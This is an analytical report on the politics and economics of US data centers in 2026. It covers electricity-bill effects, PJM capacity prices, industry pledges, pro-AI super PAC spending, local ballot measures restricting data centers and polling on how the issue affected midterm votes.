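Trump said in August that "the taxes paid, are just enormous". Whether that is true depends on the level of government. A data center usually pays property tax to the local government, while the state gives up the sales tax on its servers, so a host county can gain a lot of revenue even if the state loses money. In Ohio, the outside study that led Governor DeWine to stop granting tax breaks estimated the state's loss at over $1 billion in one year. Even if all 95,000 jobs in the ad existed only because of the tax break, the state would have given up about $10,500 per job that year, and more if some companies would have built in Ohio anyway.

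Dan Diorio, also of the Data Center Coalition, told ABC News that data centers encourage investment in domestic manufacturing. This is plausible for transformers, generators and cooling equipment, but less so for advanced chips, which account for much of the cost of an AI data center and come mostly from Taiwan.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

An electricity bill covers power, which many utilities buy at a wholesale price, and fixed costs such as lines, substations and plants, which hardly change with the amount of power people use. A data center can raise bills by pushing up the wholesale price, or by requiring new lines and plants if the utility spreads their cost over all its customers. But because a data center buys so much electricity, it can also lower bills by paying part of the fixed costs that other customers would otherwise cover.

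Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and charges every customer the same price. It buys power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and has fixed costs of $60 million a year. A new data center then adds 500 million kilowatt-hours of demand a year, an average of 57 megawatts. The average US household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Wholesale price per kWh | Price customers pay per kWh | Household's yearly bill |
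|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $60 million | 5 cents | 11 cents | $1,155 |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $60 million | 5 cents | 9 cents | $945 |
| Data center needs new lines and plants | $90 million | 5 cents | 11 cents | $1,155 |
| It needs them and the wholesale price rises | $90 million | 6 cents | 12 cents | $1,260 |

If the grid has spare capacity, the household saves $210 a year because the utility spreads the same fixed costs over 50 percent more sales. If the data center needs new equipment costing $30 million a year, fixed costs rise by the same 50 percent and the saving disappears. A 1-cent rise in the wholesale price then adds $105 a year, because the household pays it on all the power it uses.

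The household's bill depends heavily on which costs the data center pays. If the data center covered the $30 million for new equipment and still paid its usual share of the older fixed costs, the household's bill in the last case would fall to $1,050. If it covered the $30 million but contributed nothing to the older costs, the bill would stay at $1,260. Real utilities charge households more per kilowatt-hour than they charge large customers, so the terms a utility and a data center negotiate can decide whether the data center's neighbors gain or lose.

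### What studies found in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for the industry's side is *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a study by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, inflation-adjusted prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where electricity demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank. This is the pattern one would expect from the second row of the table.

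The study covers average prices for all customers, so households may have done worse. It also counts growth in demand from any source, including factories and electric cars. Cheap electricity attracts data centers, so low prices may explain some of the growth in demand.

The strongest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, and in Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. For the year starting in June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt per day. It rose to $269.92 the following year and has been at least $325 in every auction since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Capacity for a household that draws 2 kilowatts at peak times would cost about $21 a year at the 2024 price and $237 at $325.

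Joseph Bowring, who heads the grid's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion total to data centers, Utility Dive reported. Carrier Management (2026) reported that data centers raised the cost by more than 60 percent. Both figures are correct, because the second is measured against the roughly $10.1 billion the auction would have cost without data centers. For the household drawing 2 kilowatts, the data centers' share comes to about $90 a year.

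PJM (2026) points out that the $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay, because some suppliers own their plants or have contracts at other prices. However, a price cap held down prices in the last three auctions, so without it the shortage of power plants would have cost more.

Much of this cost comes from data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. PJM (2025) had raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts, nearly all of it for data centers. Customers will start paying for that auction in June 2027, even if many of the projects are late or never open. New Jersey's investigation found that uncertainty about data centers' future demand also discourages investors from building power plants, which helps keep supply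 short.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the Berkeley data end in 2024, and the first of PJM's high prices took effect in June 2025. Growing demand probably lowered prices while much of the grid had spare capacity, and data centers have since raised costs in PJM, where supply has not kept up. The PJM results are weak evidence about bills in Georgia, Texas or Wisconsin, which are on other grids, although candidates there made much the same attack.

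Local forecasts also differ. Virginia's state study warned of higher electricity bills for residents, while DTE expected the Saline Township contracts to save its other Michigan customers money. DTE's estimate deserves more suspicion than the state's because the company wanted approval for those contracts.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy enough new power generation to meet their needs and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require. They also pledged to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity.

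Together, these promises address both ways data centers raise bills. New power plants would keep the wholesale price down, and payments for upgrades would spare other customers from covering them. But the plants have to be ready before the data centers are, or the wholesale price will rise in the meantime. Four months after the pledge, PJM failed for the third auction in a row to secure as much future supply as it needs.

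Little binds the companies to the pledge they signed. Trump's proclamation makes the pledge national policy but sets no penalty for breaking it, and describes the companies' rate negotiations as voluntary. A briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, calls the approach "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates".

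State rules and contracts with utilities are much easier to enforce. Ohio requires data centers to pay for 85 percent of the power they subscribe to even if they use less, Portuondo reported, and Michigan has a similar rule at 80 percent. These minimum payments protect other customers if a utility builds for a data center that closes early or never opens, but they do not by themselves protect anyone from higher wholesale prices.

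In July, Trump extended the pledge to utilities, developers and state leaders. Several new signatories said they were already doing what it asked. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking", according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). The head of the utility company PPL pointed to "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs" that its utilities had set up early. The pledge may have encouraged other utilities to propose similar rates. It also gave Republicans such as Georgia Governor Brian Kemp a way to support both data centers and lower bills.

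### Trump's defense and the "data center dividend"

In August, Trump kept defending data centers as many Republican candidates moved away from the industry, but he admitted that they needed "a little public relations help", Levy reported. He also warned that communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. The warning was unlikely to persuade people who had spent months asking for more information at hearings.

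By October, Trump was suggesting that companies should pay people who live near their data centers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, had been among the first to promote a "data center dividend", modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which sends residents a share of the state's oil and mineral revenue. On October 20, Trump told reporters that residents or local teachers could receive a payout. The next day he urged companies on social media to "MAKE DEALS" with their host towns, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026).

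Trump said data centers had become "extremely popular" once a financial deal was in place, but he did not name one. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) noted that he gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds or timetable.

*Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* (Quasim, 2026) reported that Trump also claimed new large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity". However, the companies signed the pledge voluntarily, and it lets them buy electricity from others instead of generating their own.

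Shortly before Trump's post, in early to mid-October, Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept in exchange for a data center near them. A majority said no amount would be enough, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who would take the money, the median was around $10,000. The average was $146,000 because a number of people entered the maximum of $999,999.

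Developers could afford to pay residents the median sum. Paying $10,000 each to 5,000 residents would cost $50 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of a $7 billion project like the one in Saline Township. But cash alone cannot win over a majority if more than half of a town would refuse any sum. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, residents compared the developer NorthPoint's offer of $10,000 each to a bribe.

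The Nebraska farmer Judy Stroy's remark about land prices suggests that people may refuse money more readily in a survey than when someone actually offers it. But unlike a landowner who sells and can move away, a neighbor who takes $10,000 has to live beside the data center.

Heatmap News concluded that the dividend "appears to have backfired" because Republicans lost anyway. The election is a poor test of the dividend's effect, since Trump promoted it on social media only 13 days before the vote and few people, if any, had received a payment.

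### Pro-AI super PACs

The industry also spent heavily on the campaign. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation of AI and a single national law that would override state laws. Donnelly and Takver found that it had received about $126 million by late October 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

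A rival network, Public First (separate from the polling firm of the same name), supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

The networks' biggest fight was over AI regulation rather than data centers. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's AI safety law, in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little. Sledge put the two networks' spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was still over 40 percent of what they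 spent in all primaries.

After that, the super PACs mostly avoided close races. As of late October, contested general election races had received only 5 percent of their direct spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of its affiliates backed the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

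Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, defended data centers more directly. In late August it had about $50 million in cash and announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, along with a new super PAC, Building the Future. It argued that the country should build what it needs to lead in AI, but with conditions on data centers that protect families, communities and the environment. According to *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026), it also praised Texas Governor Greg Abbott for making companies pay for what they consume, even though Abbott had just paused new grid connections.

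| Group | Target | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores, New York House primary | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost to another supporter of AI safety |
| Leading the Future affiliates | For Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Build American AI | Issue ads in Ohio | At least $2.5 million | Sherrod Brown, a critic of data centers, won the Senate race |
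| Build American AI | Issue ads in Wisconsin | $1.5 million | David Crowley won the governorship after endorsing a pause |
| Build American AI | Issue ads in Kansas | $1.1 million | Governor's race still undecided on November 6 |

Build American AI's ads did not endorse candidates, so the last three results are only a rough guide to whether the ads worked. The ads were also a small part of what voters saw, since the $5.1 million the group spent in the three states is a little over 1 percent of the $380 million that campaigns spent nationally on television ads mentioning data centers.

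Most of the technology money spent on Ohio's Senate race was unrelated to data centers. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, two years after its main super PAC took credit for removing him, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

The groups supporting data centers had little to show for their spending, as Ruddock writes, but that doesn't mean their support hurt the candidates. Stan reported that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. Since Public First's Republicans also did badly, the national swing to Democrats explains the losses better than any candidate's position on AI. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

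### The industry after the election

On November 5, two days after the vote, OpenAI published a blueprint for legislation and the National Community Compact, a set of commitments to the places where it builds. It promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). It also said it would report on its data centers' impact. OpenAI said it was working on the pledges before the election (Moon, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*, 2026).

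The electricity promise adds little to the one OpenAI signed in March. It is narrower in that it excludes the Saline Township project, which is already under construction, and any campus that OpenAI uses but another company owns.

The blueprint may matter more, because OpenAI proposed rules that would protect residents no matter who builds the data centers. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* says host communities should have a clear say. The company asked federal, state and local officials for "clear rules for how the industry builds". A law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI would not be alone in paying for better terms.

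Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told ABC News that developers must keep trying to build trust, and that the industry knew many of the winners had promised a moratorium. "We should expect them to want to deliver on those promises," he said, but he predicted "real world consequences", including lost tax revenue and lost payments from technology companies.

How much a community would lose by blocking data centers depends on whether a developer wants to build there and what tax breaks the project would get. Maine's moratorium would have blocked a project that the town of Jay wanted, while many of the Nebraska counties that paused data centers had no proposed projects.

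## Local ballot measures on 3 November 2026

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers. The side favoring limits on data centers won all but one. These results are better evidence of opinion on data centers than the races for governor or Congress, where voters were also judging the candidates, the parties and the economy.

### How a question reaches the ballot

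After officials approve a rezoning, residents can petition for a referendum to uphold or overturn it. In Augusta Township, Michigan, about 90 percent of voters chose in August to overturn the rezoning for a billion-dollar data center, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). Residents can also propose their own rule through an initiative. Many of these initiatives amend the city charter, because a later council can repeal an ordinance but usually needs voters' consent to change the charter.

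Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that citizens started more than half of the measures. Local governments also put questions to voters. Boulder City, Nevada, asked whether to allow data centers on a tract of land in the Eldorado Valley, and voters said no. Other questions are advisory, which leaves the decision with officials.

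Officials often resist these petitions. In April, the village council of Ashville, Ohio, approved terms with the company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas power plant, and declared the resolution an emergency. The village argued that this ruled out a referendum, but the Ohio Supreme Court disagreed and ordered it to send the petitions to the county board of elections, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). The board could still have stopped the vote by finding the deal administrative, since Ohio allows referendums only on legislative acts, but it let the vote go ahead. About 80 percent of voters rejected the deal.

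In Trenton, Ohio, residents filed a petition for a charter amendment to ban data centers, with 336 valid signatures. Based on the totals in Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, that was 26 percent of the number who voted in the last city election but only 4 percent of registered voters. The city council did not certify the petition, and residents needed another order from the state supreme court to get a vote on the amendment.

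### Wilmington, Ohio

In February 2026, Wilmington's city council voted 5 to 2 to rezone four parcels totaling about 546 acres from rural residential to light industrial. Residents and planning officials had opposed the change, according to WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*. The land was meant for Ardent Technologies, WHIO reported, and the council had already rezoned about 500 acres for a separate Amazon data center.

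Opponents had to collect 1,122 valid signatures, or 35 percent of the number of city voters in the last election for governor. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* says they filed 1,529 on March 20 and lists the proposed data center's value as $6 billion. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but the new zoning remained, so another company could have used it. In November, about 80 percent of voters rejected each of the four rezonings.

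The vote was probably easier because the developer had left, so residents had no specific jobs or tax revenue to give up. It also did not affect the Amazon site. Residents had also tried to get a broader restriction on data centers onto the ballot, but the Ohio Supreme Court blocked it in September, according to *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (Shakur, 2026). Residents said they would try again.

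### 46 of 47, or 40 of 41

The polling firm Redbud Consulting ran a tracker of the local measures. Its founder's analysis, *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), reports that the side favoring limits on data centers won 46 of 47 measures and 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 40 wins for that side in 41 measures. Neither source explains the difference, but sorting Ballotpedia's list into the tracker's categories accounts for most of it.

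| Type of measure | Redbud's count | Ballotpedia's count | Average restrict share (Redbud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote | 10 | 9 | 81% |
| Specific project or site | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 5 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 3 | 74% |
| Ban with a size limit or other exceptions | 14 | 12 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not name data centers | 5 | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 | 1 | 87% |
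| Total | 47 | 41 | |

Four of the six extra measures are moratoria in Maine, and the other two are an advisory vote and a ban. Maine does not report results for local questions, so the tracker took them from each town, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Bangor Daily News' *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (2026) supports the higher count. Seven of the eight towns adopted temporary halts, and North Berwick adopted a permanent ban. Ballotpedia probably missed some of the towns.

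Ballotpedia later also published a figure of 46 out of 47, but for a different set of measures. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counted the 41 measures from November plus six from earlier in the year. The restrict side had won all six of the earlier votes.

The restrict side won 73 percent of all votes. Mahoney wrote that 77 percent of voters rejected data centers, but that figure is the tracker's median across measures, which gives a village the same weight as a city. Both totals count Wilmington's four rezonings as four measures. If they counted as one, the tracker's result would be 43 of 44. Either way, the restrict side won almost everywhere, usually by a lot.

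### Ohio's 21 measures and Conserve Ohio

Eighteen Ohio communities voted on 21 measures, and the side favoring restrictions won all of them. Many of the measures grew out of a failed statewide campaign. Volunteers from rural Brown and Adams counties wanted to amend the state constitution to prohibit data centers above 25 megawatts, enough to power about 20,000 households. They had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of Ohio's 88 counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). As the July 1 deadline approached, they had 76,626 signatures, about 19 percent of the number required, and postponed the attempt until 2027, according to *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026).

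The campaign, Conserve Ohio, did much better locally. Nine communities passed initiatives modeled on its amendment, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Ruddock, who describes the group as bipartisan, counted ten charter amendments that it supported, and all ten passed. "These were not just barely wins," its co-founder Jessica Baker said. The group then asked state legislators for a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year.

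News reports often call these amendments bans, but many of them allow smaller data centers. Trenton's amendment passed 80 to 20 percent and limits new data centers to 25 megawatts, according to *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026). That limit is still low enough to keep out hyperscale projects. The vote blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for Amazon and left in doubt the future of another data center, which is already under construction, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026).

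Voters in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, approved a data center ban. In June, a company had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant there that would sell its power to a data center next door. Piqua's voters banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center the year before.

### The effect of the question

The restrict side generally did best when voters could picture what they were rejecting. It averaged 79 percent of the vote on specific projects, 81 percent on advisory questions, most of which asked directly whether people wanted data centers, and 71 percent on bans above a size threshold. It averaged only 51 percent on procedural rules that never mention data centers, or 57 percent without Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where it lost.

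Lundry also found that the restrict side averaged 76 percent on the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64 percent on the nine that did not. But Harwood, one of the nine, accounts for almost half of that gap. The other eight averaged about 69 percent.

These comparisons are between different towns, so they do not isolate the effect of the wording. The procedural measures also covered more than data centers. In Grove City, Ohio, 55 percent of voters approved a measure requiring a public vote on any development, including a factory, that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, voters could get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant only by adopting township zoning, which also restricts what they can do with their own land. Many rural landowners dislike zoning, so the 53 percent vote in favor may understate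 opposition to the data center.

The restrict side won all 13 measures on which a yes vote would have allowed or supported data centers, and 33 of the 34 on which a yes vote would have restricted them. Its success therefore can't be explained mainly by voters rejecting whatever they do not fully understand, since that would have helped it only when a no vote meant no data center.

### Harwood, North Dakota

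The developer Applied Digital is building a 280-megawatt data center in Harwood, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. The public learned of the project in August 2025, and the city council approved it the next month. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Software developer Michael Swartz and other residents then formed the group Voices of Harwood and drafted a charter amendment.

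The amendment would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. It would not have affected the data center already being built. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that voters rejected the amendment 325 to 105. The headline is misleading because Harwood residents were not voting on whether to have a data center. Hankey said the requirements would also have applied to other businesses and been "financially burdensome to a city our size".

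The regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers against the amendment, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz complained that the ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome than it was, and said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. By contrast, the measure that banned data centers in Monterey Park, California, in June had no formal opposition, Governing reported.

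Any of these differences could explain the result, and we can't tell from one town which mattered most. Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote on December 15 on whether to ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more, in response to a project that has not begun construction. If Mandan approves the ban, Harwood's vote will look more like a reaction to its particular amendment than a sign that North Dakotans welcome data centers.

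### How many Trump voters must have backed restriction

Ballots are secret, but if the same people voted in both elections, the results can show the minimum share of Trump's 2024 voters who supported restrictions. Morgan County, Illinois, is the best case because its data center vote and presidential result both cover the whole county. Trump won about 66 percent there, and 88 percent voted for restriction. Even if the 12 percent who voted against restriction were all Trump voters, 54 of every 66 Trump voters, or about 82 percent, supported it.

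The table applies the same calculation to four places in Ohio. Trump's shares are approximate and cover the surrounding county, except in Morgan County. The last column gives the share of voters that Trump supporters must have made up for the result to prove that most of them backed restriction.

| Place | Restrict share | Trump's share in the county, 2024 | Minimum share of Trump voters for restriction | Trump share needed to prove a majority |
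|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | 88% | About 66% | 82% | Over 24% |
| Wilmington (Clinton County) | 80% | About 75% | 73% | Over 40% |
| Trenton (Butler County) | 80% | About 62% | 68% | Over 40% |
| Piqua (Miami County) | 67% | About 72% | 54% | Over 67% |
| Sprigg Township (Adams County) | 53% | About 82% | 43% | Over 94% |

Most Trump voters in Morgan County, Wilmington and Trenton very likely supported restricting data centers. Wilmington is probably less Republican than the countryside around it, but even if Trump won only 60 percent in the city, at least two-thirds of his voters there would have opposed the rezonings. Piqua's result is too close to the threshold to prove that most Trump voters there supported restriction, and Sprigg Township's result cannot prove it either way.

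The main weakness of these estimates is the assumption about turnout. 2026 was a good year for Democrats, and some of Trump's supporters probably stayed home. If they made up 55 percent of Morgan County's voters instead of 66, the minimum share of them who voted against data centers would fall to 78 percent. Some voters also leave local questions blank. The true shares are probably higher than these minimums, though, because some of the people who voted for data centers must have been Democrats.

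The calculation proves less about Harris voters in such Republican places. In Wilmington, it shows only that a minimum of about a fifth of the people who did not vote for Trump opposed the rezonings, although the polls make it likely that most did. In Democratic cities, the calculation proves less about Trump voters. In Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83 percent of voters chose to lock in the city's ban, with ballots still being counted. If a third of its voters had backed Trump, the result would show only that a minimum of about half of them supported the ban.

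### Places that never voted

The places that held these votes are not a random sample. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, and many were on the ballot because angry residents collected signatures. Where fewer people objected, petitions tended to fail. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Some places with strong opposition also held no vote. A judge ruled that a tax incentive in Independence, Missouri, could not be put to a referendum, and the city council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a disputed ordinance instead of sending it to voters.

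This selection probably explains why Republican support for restriction looks stronger in the local results than in national polls. That support was at least 82 percent in Morgan County, far above the 52 to 63 percent of Republicans who opposed a local data center in most surveys. Across all the measures, though, the restrict side's 73 percent is close to the 71 percent of Americans who told Gallup in March they opposed a data center in their area. The votes support the polls' finding of widespread local opposition, but they cannot show how a town that wants a project, such as Jay, Maine, would have voted.

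## Whether the issue moved votes for Congress and governor

The evidence suggests that Republicans lost some votes for Congress and governor over data centers, but probably too few to change most results. People who rejected a data center on the local part of their ballots also voted for Congress and, in most states, for governor, but many would have backed the same candidates anyway. A voter can oppose data centers without thinking about them in a Senate race, or can honestly call them a major factor and still vote for their usual party.

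### Opposition among people who voted

Exit polls confirmed the opposition found in earlier surveys. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a data center in their community. Lundry puts the national figure at 76 percent, with 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed.

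NBC's exit poll also found 76 percent opposed. CBS and NBC have shared an exit poll in past elections, so the two figures may come from the same interviews. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). It found about three-quarters opposed, so the overall level of opposition is not in much doubt.

Republican opposition was near the top of the range in pre-election polls, while Democratic opposition was well above it. The 25-point gap between the parties was slightly wider than in any of those polls. The comparison is rough because most of the earlier polls covered all adults or registered voters.

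Most opponents of data centers voted for Democratic candidates, and CBS News concluded that the opposition "benefited Democratic candidates". But most opponents would have voted Democratic anyway, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers. Suppose that 36 percent of voters were Democrats, 30 percent independents and 34 percent Republicans, which reproduces the overall 76 percent, and that 95 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 5 percent of Republicans voted Democratic, whatever they thought of data centers. About 59 percent of opponents would then have voted Democratic without the issue changing a single vote.

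Most Republicans opposed a local data center, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party. If 5 of every 100 crossed over, as in the example, at least 57 of every 100 opposed a data center nearby and did not vote for a Democrat. So for most Republican voters, opposition was not enough reason to leave the party. Some also had a Republican candidate who wanted to restrict data centers, so they did not have to choose between their party and the issue.

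### How important voters said the issue was

Estimates of the issue's importance range from 1 percent to 56 percent, depending on the question. Most of the figures below come from Lundry. The October NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

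| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were crucial | 23% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
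| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

NBC's 56 percent combines the 23 percent who chose "crucial" with the 33 percent who chose "major". The "crucial" share alone is close to the AP's 1 in 4, so the two surveys do not contradict each other.

Voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, so Reason overstated the result when it presented data centers as a top issue for a majority of voters. AI and data centers ranked well behind government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

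Questions that allow only one answer, by contrast, understate the issue's influence. A person angry about an electric bill would probably choose the cost of living, even if they blamed a data center for the bill. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each and water use at 13 percent. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. The 1 to 3 percent who named AI or data centers therefore include only single-issue voters.

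Lundry argues that data centers were the part of the affordability problem that people could see and vote against. "You can't vote down grocery prices," he writes. This explains the lopsided local results well but explains less about Congress, because a voter angry about grocery prices could vote against the party in power.

Even a few single-issue voters could matter in a close race. If the 3 percent in TrueDot's survey would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, but all voted Democratic because of data centers, the Democratic margin would grow by 3 points. The real figure must be smaller, since Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers and many of these voters would have voted Democratic anyway.

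Voters can also want the government to act on an issue without basing their vote on it. Cygnal's respondents ranked AI last among the factors in their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. TrueDot found that 10 percent wanted data centers to be the federal government's priority in 2027, compared with 38 percent for the economy and 27 percent for grocery costs.

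### TrueDot's experiment with wording

TrueDot also tested how much a question's format changes the answer. OpenAI paid for the survey, which covered 1,952 registered voters and is dated October 29. According to Lundry, the pollster randomly split the sample in half.

Pollsters asked half of the respondents how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only the people who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote.

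With about 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points. The difference was 24 points, so the question format must have caused nearly all of it. Asking how much something mattered implies that it mattered somewhat, and people who dislike data centers may be reluctant to choose the bottom of the scale. The yes-or-no question makes it easy to say that the issue played no part. Its figure may also be too low, because "no" is the quickest answer and avoids a follow-up.

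Exit polls like NBC's ask voters to rate an issue's importance, much as TrueDot's direct question does, and the two results are almost identical, at 56 and 57 percent. If asking a yes-or-no question first reduced NBC's figure by the same proportion, about 32 percent of voters would call AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The figures for corruption and the cost of living would presumably fall too, so the exit poll's ranking of issues is more reliable than any single percentage.

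OpenAI builds and uses data centers, so it had an interest in showing politicians that few people base their votes on them. This matters less for the experiment than for an ordinary poll, because a biased sample or a slanted earlier question would have affected both halves equally and could not explain the difference between them. OpenAI's funding is a better reason to doubt the 3 percent figure, but NBC's October poll found the same share with a similar question.

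Asked what had affected their vote, 28 percent of survey respondents chose "politicians aren't listening", compared with 23 percent who chose the data centers themselves. This fits what residents said at local hearings. A candidate could respond to the complaint about not listening without promising to stop construction.

None of these questions can show whether anyone voted differently. People often misjudge why they chose a candidate, and a loyal Democrat may sincerely name data centers as a reason for a vote they would have cast anyway.

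### Republican counties with data centers

Election returns are better evidence of changed votes. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes an analysis by Humans First, the conservative group behind the July protests. The group compared returns with records of data center projects in 1,540 counties across 16 states and claimed to find a "data center penalty" for Republicans.

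Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than the rest of their state. The group found such a gap in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of 27 races for governor and senator.

Humans First then looked only at counties that Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024. Those with large data centers moved 2.1 points further toward Democrats than comparable counties without projects. This difference is not adjusted for other county characteristics.

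For strongly Republican counties where developers had only proposed a data center, Humans First did adjust for past voting, recent voting trends, population, racial and ethnic makeup, and whether the county was rural or urban. The remaining gap was 1.1 points. The 2.1-point and 1.1-point gaps are for different sets of counties, so comparing them does not show how much the adjustments reduced the gap.

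According to the memo, the number of Republican votes fell 1.1 percent more in strongly Republican counties that already had large data centers than in comparable counties. The number of Democratic votes did not change significantly. This 1.1 percent figure is separate from the other 1.1 in the memo.

The simplest explanation for that pattern is that some Republicans stayed home or left the race blank, and few switched parties. In a county that would otherwise have had 14,000 Republican and 6,000 Democratic votes, a 1.1 percent fall in the Republican vote would cut the party's lead by 154 votes. If those 154 people voted Democratic instead, the lead would fall by 308.

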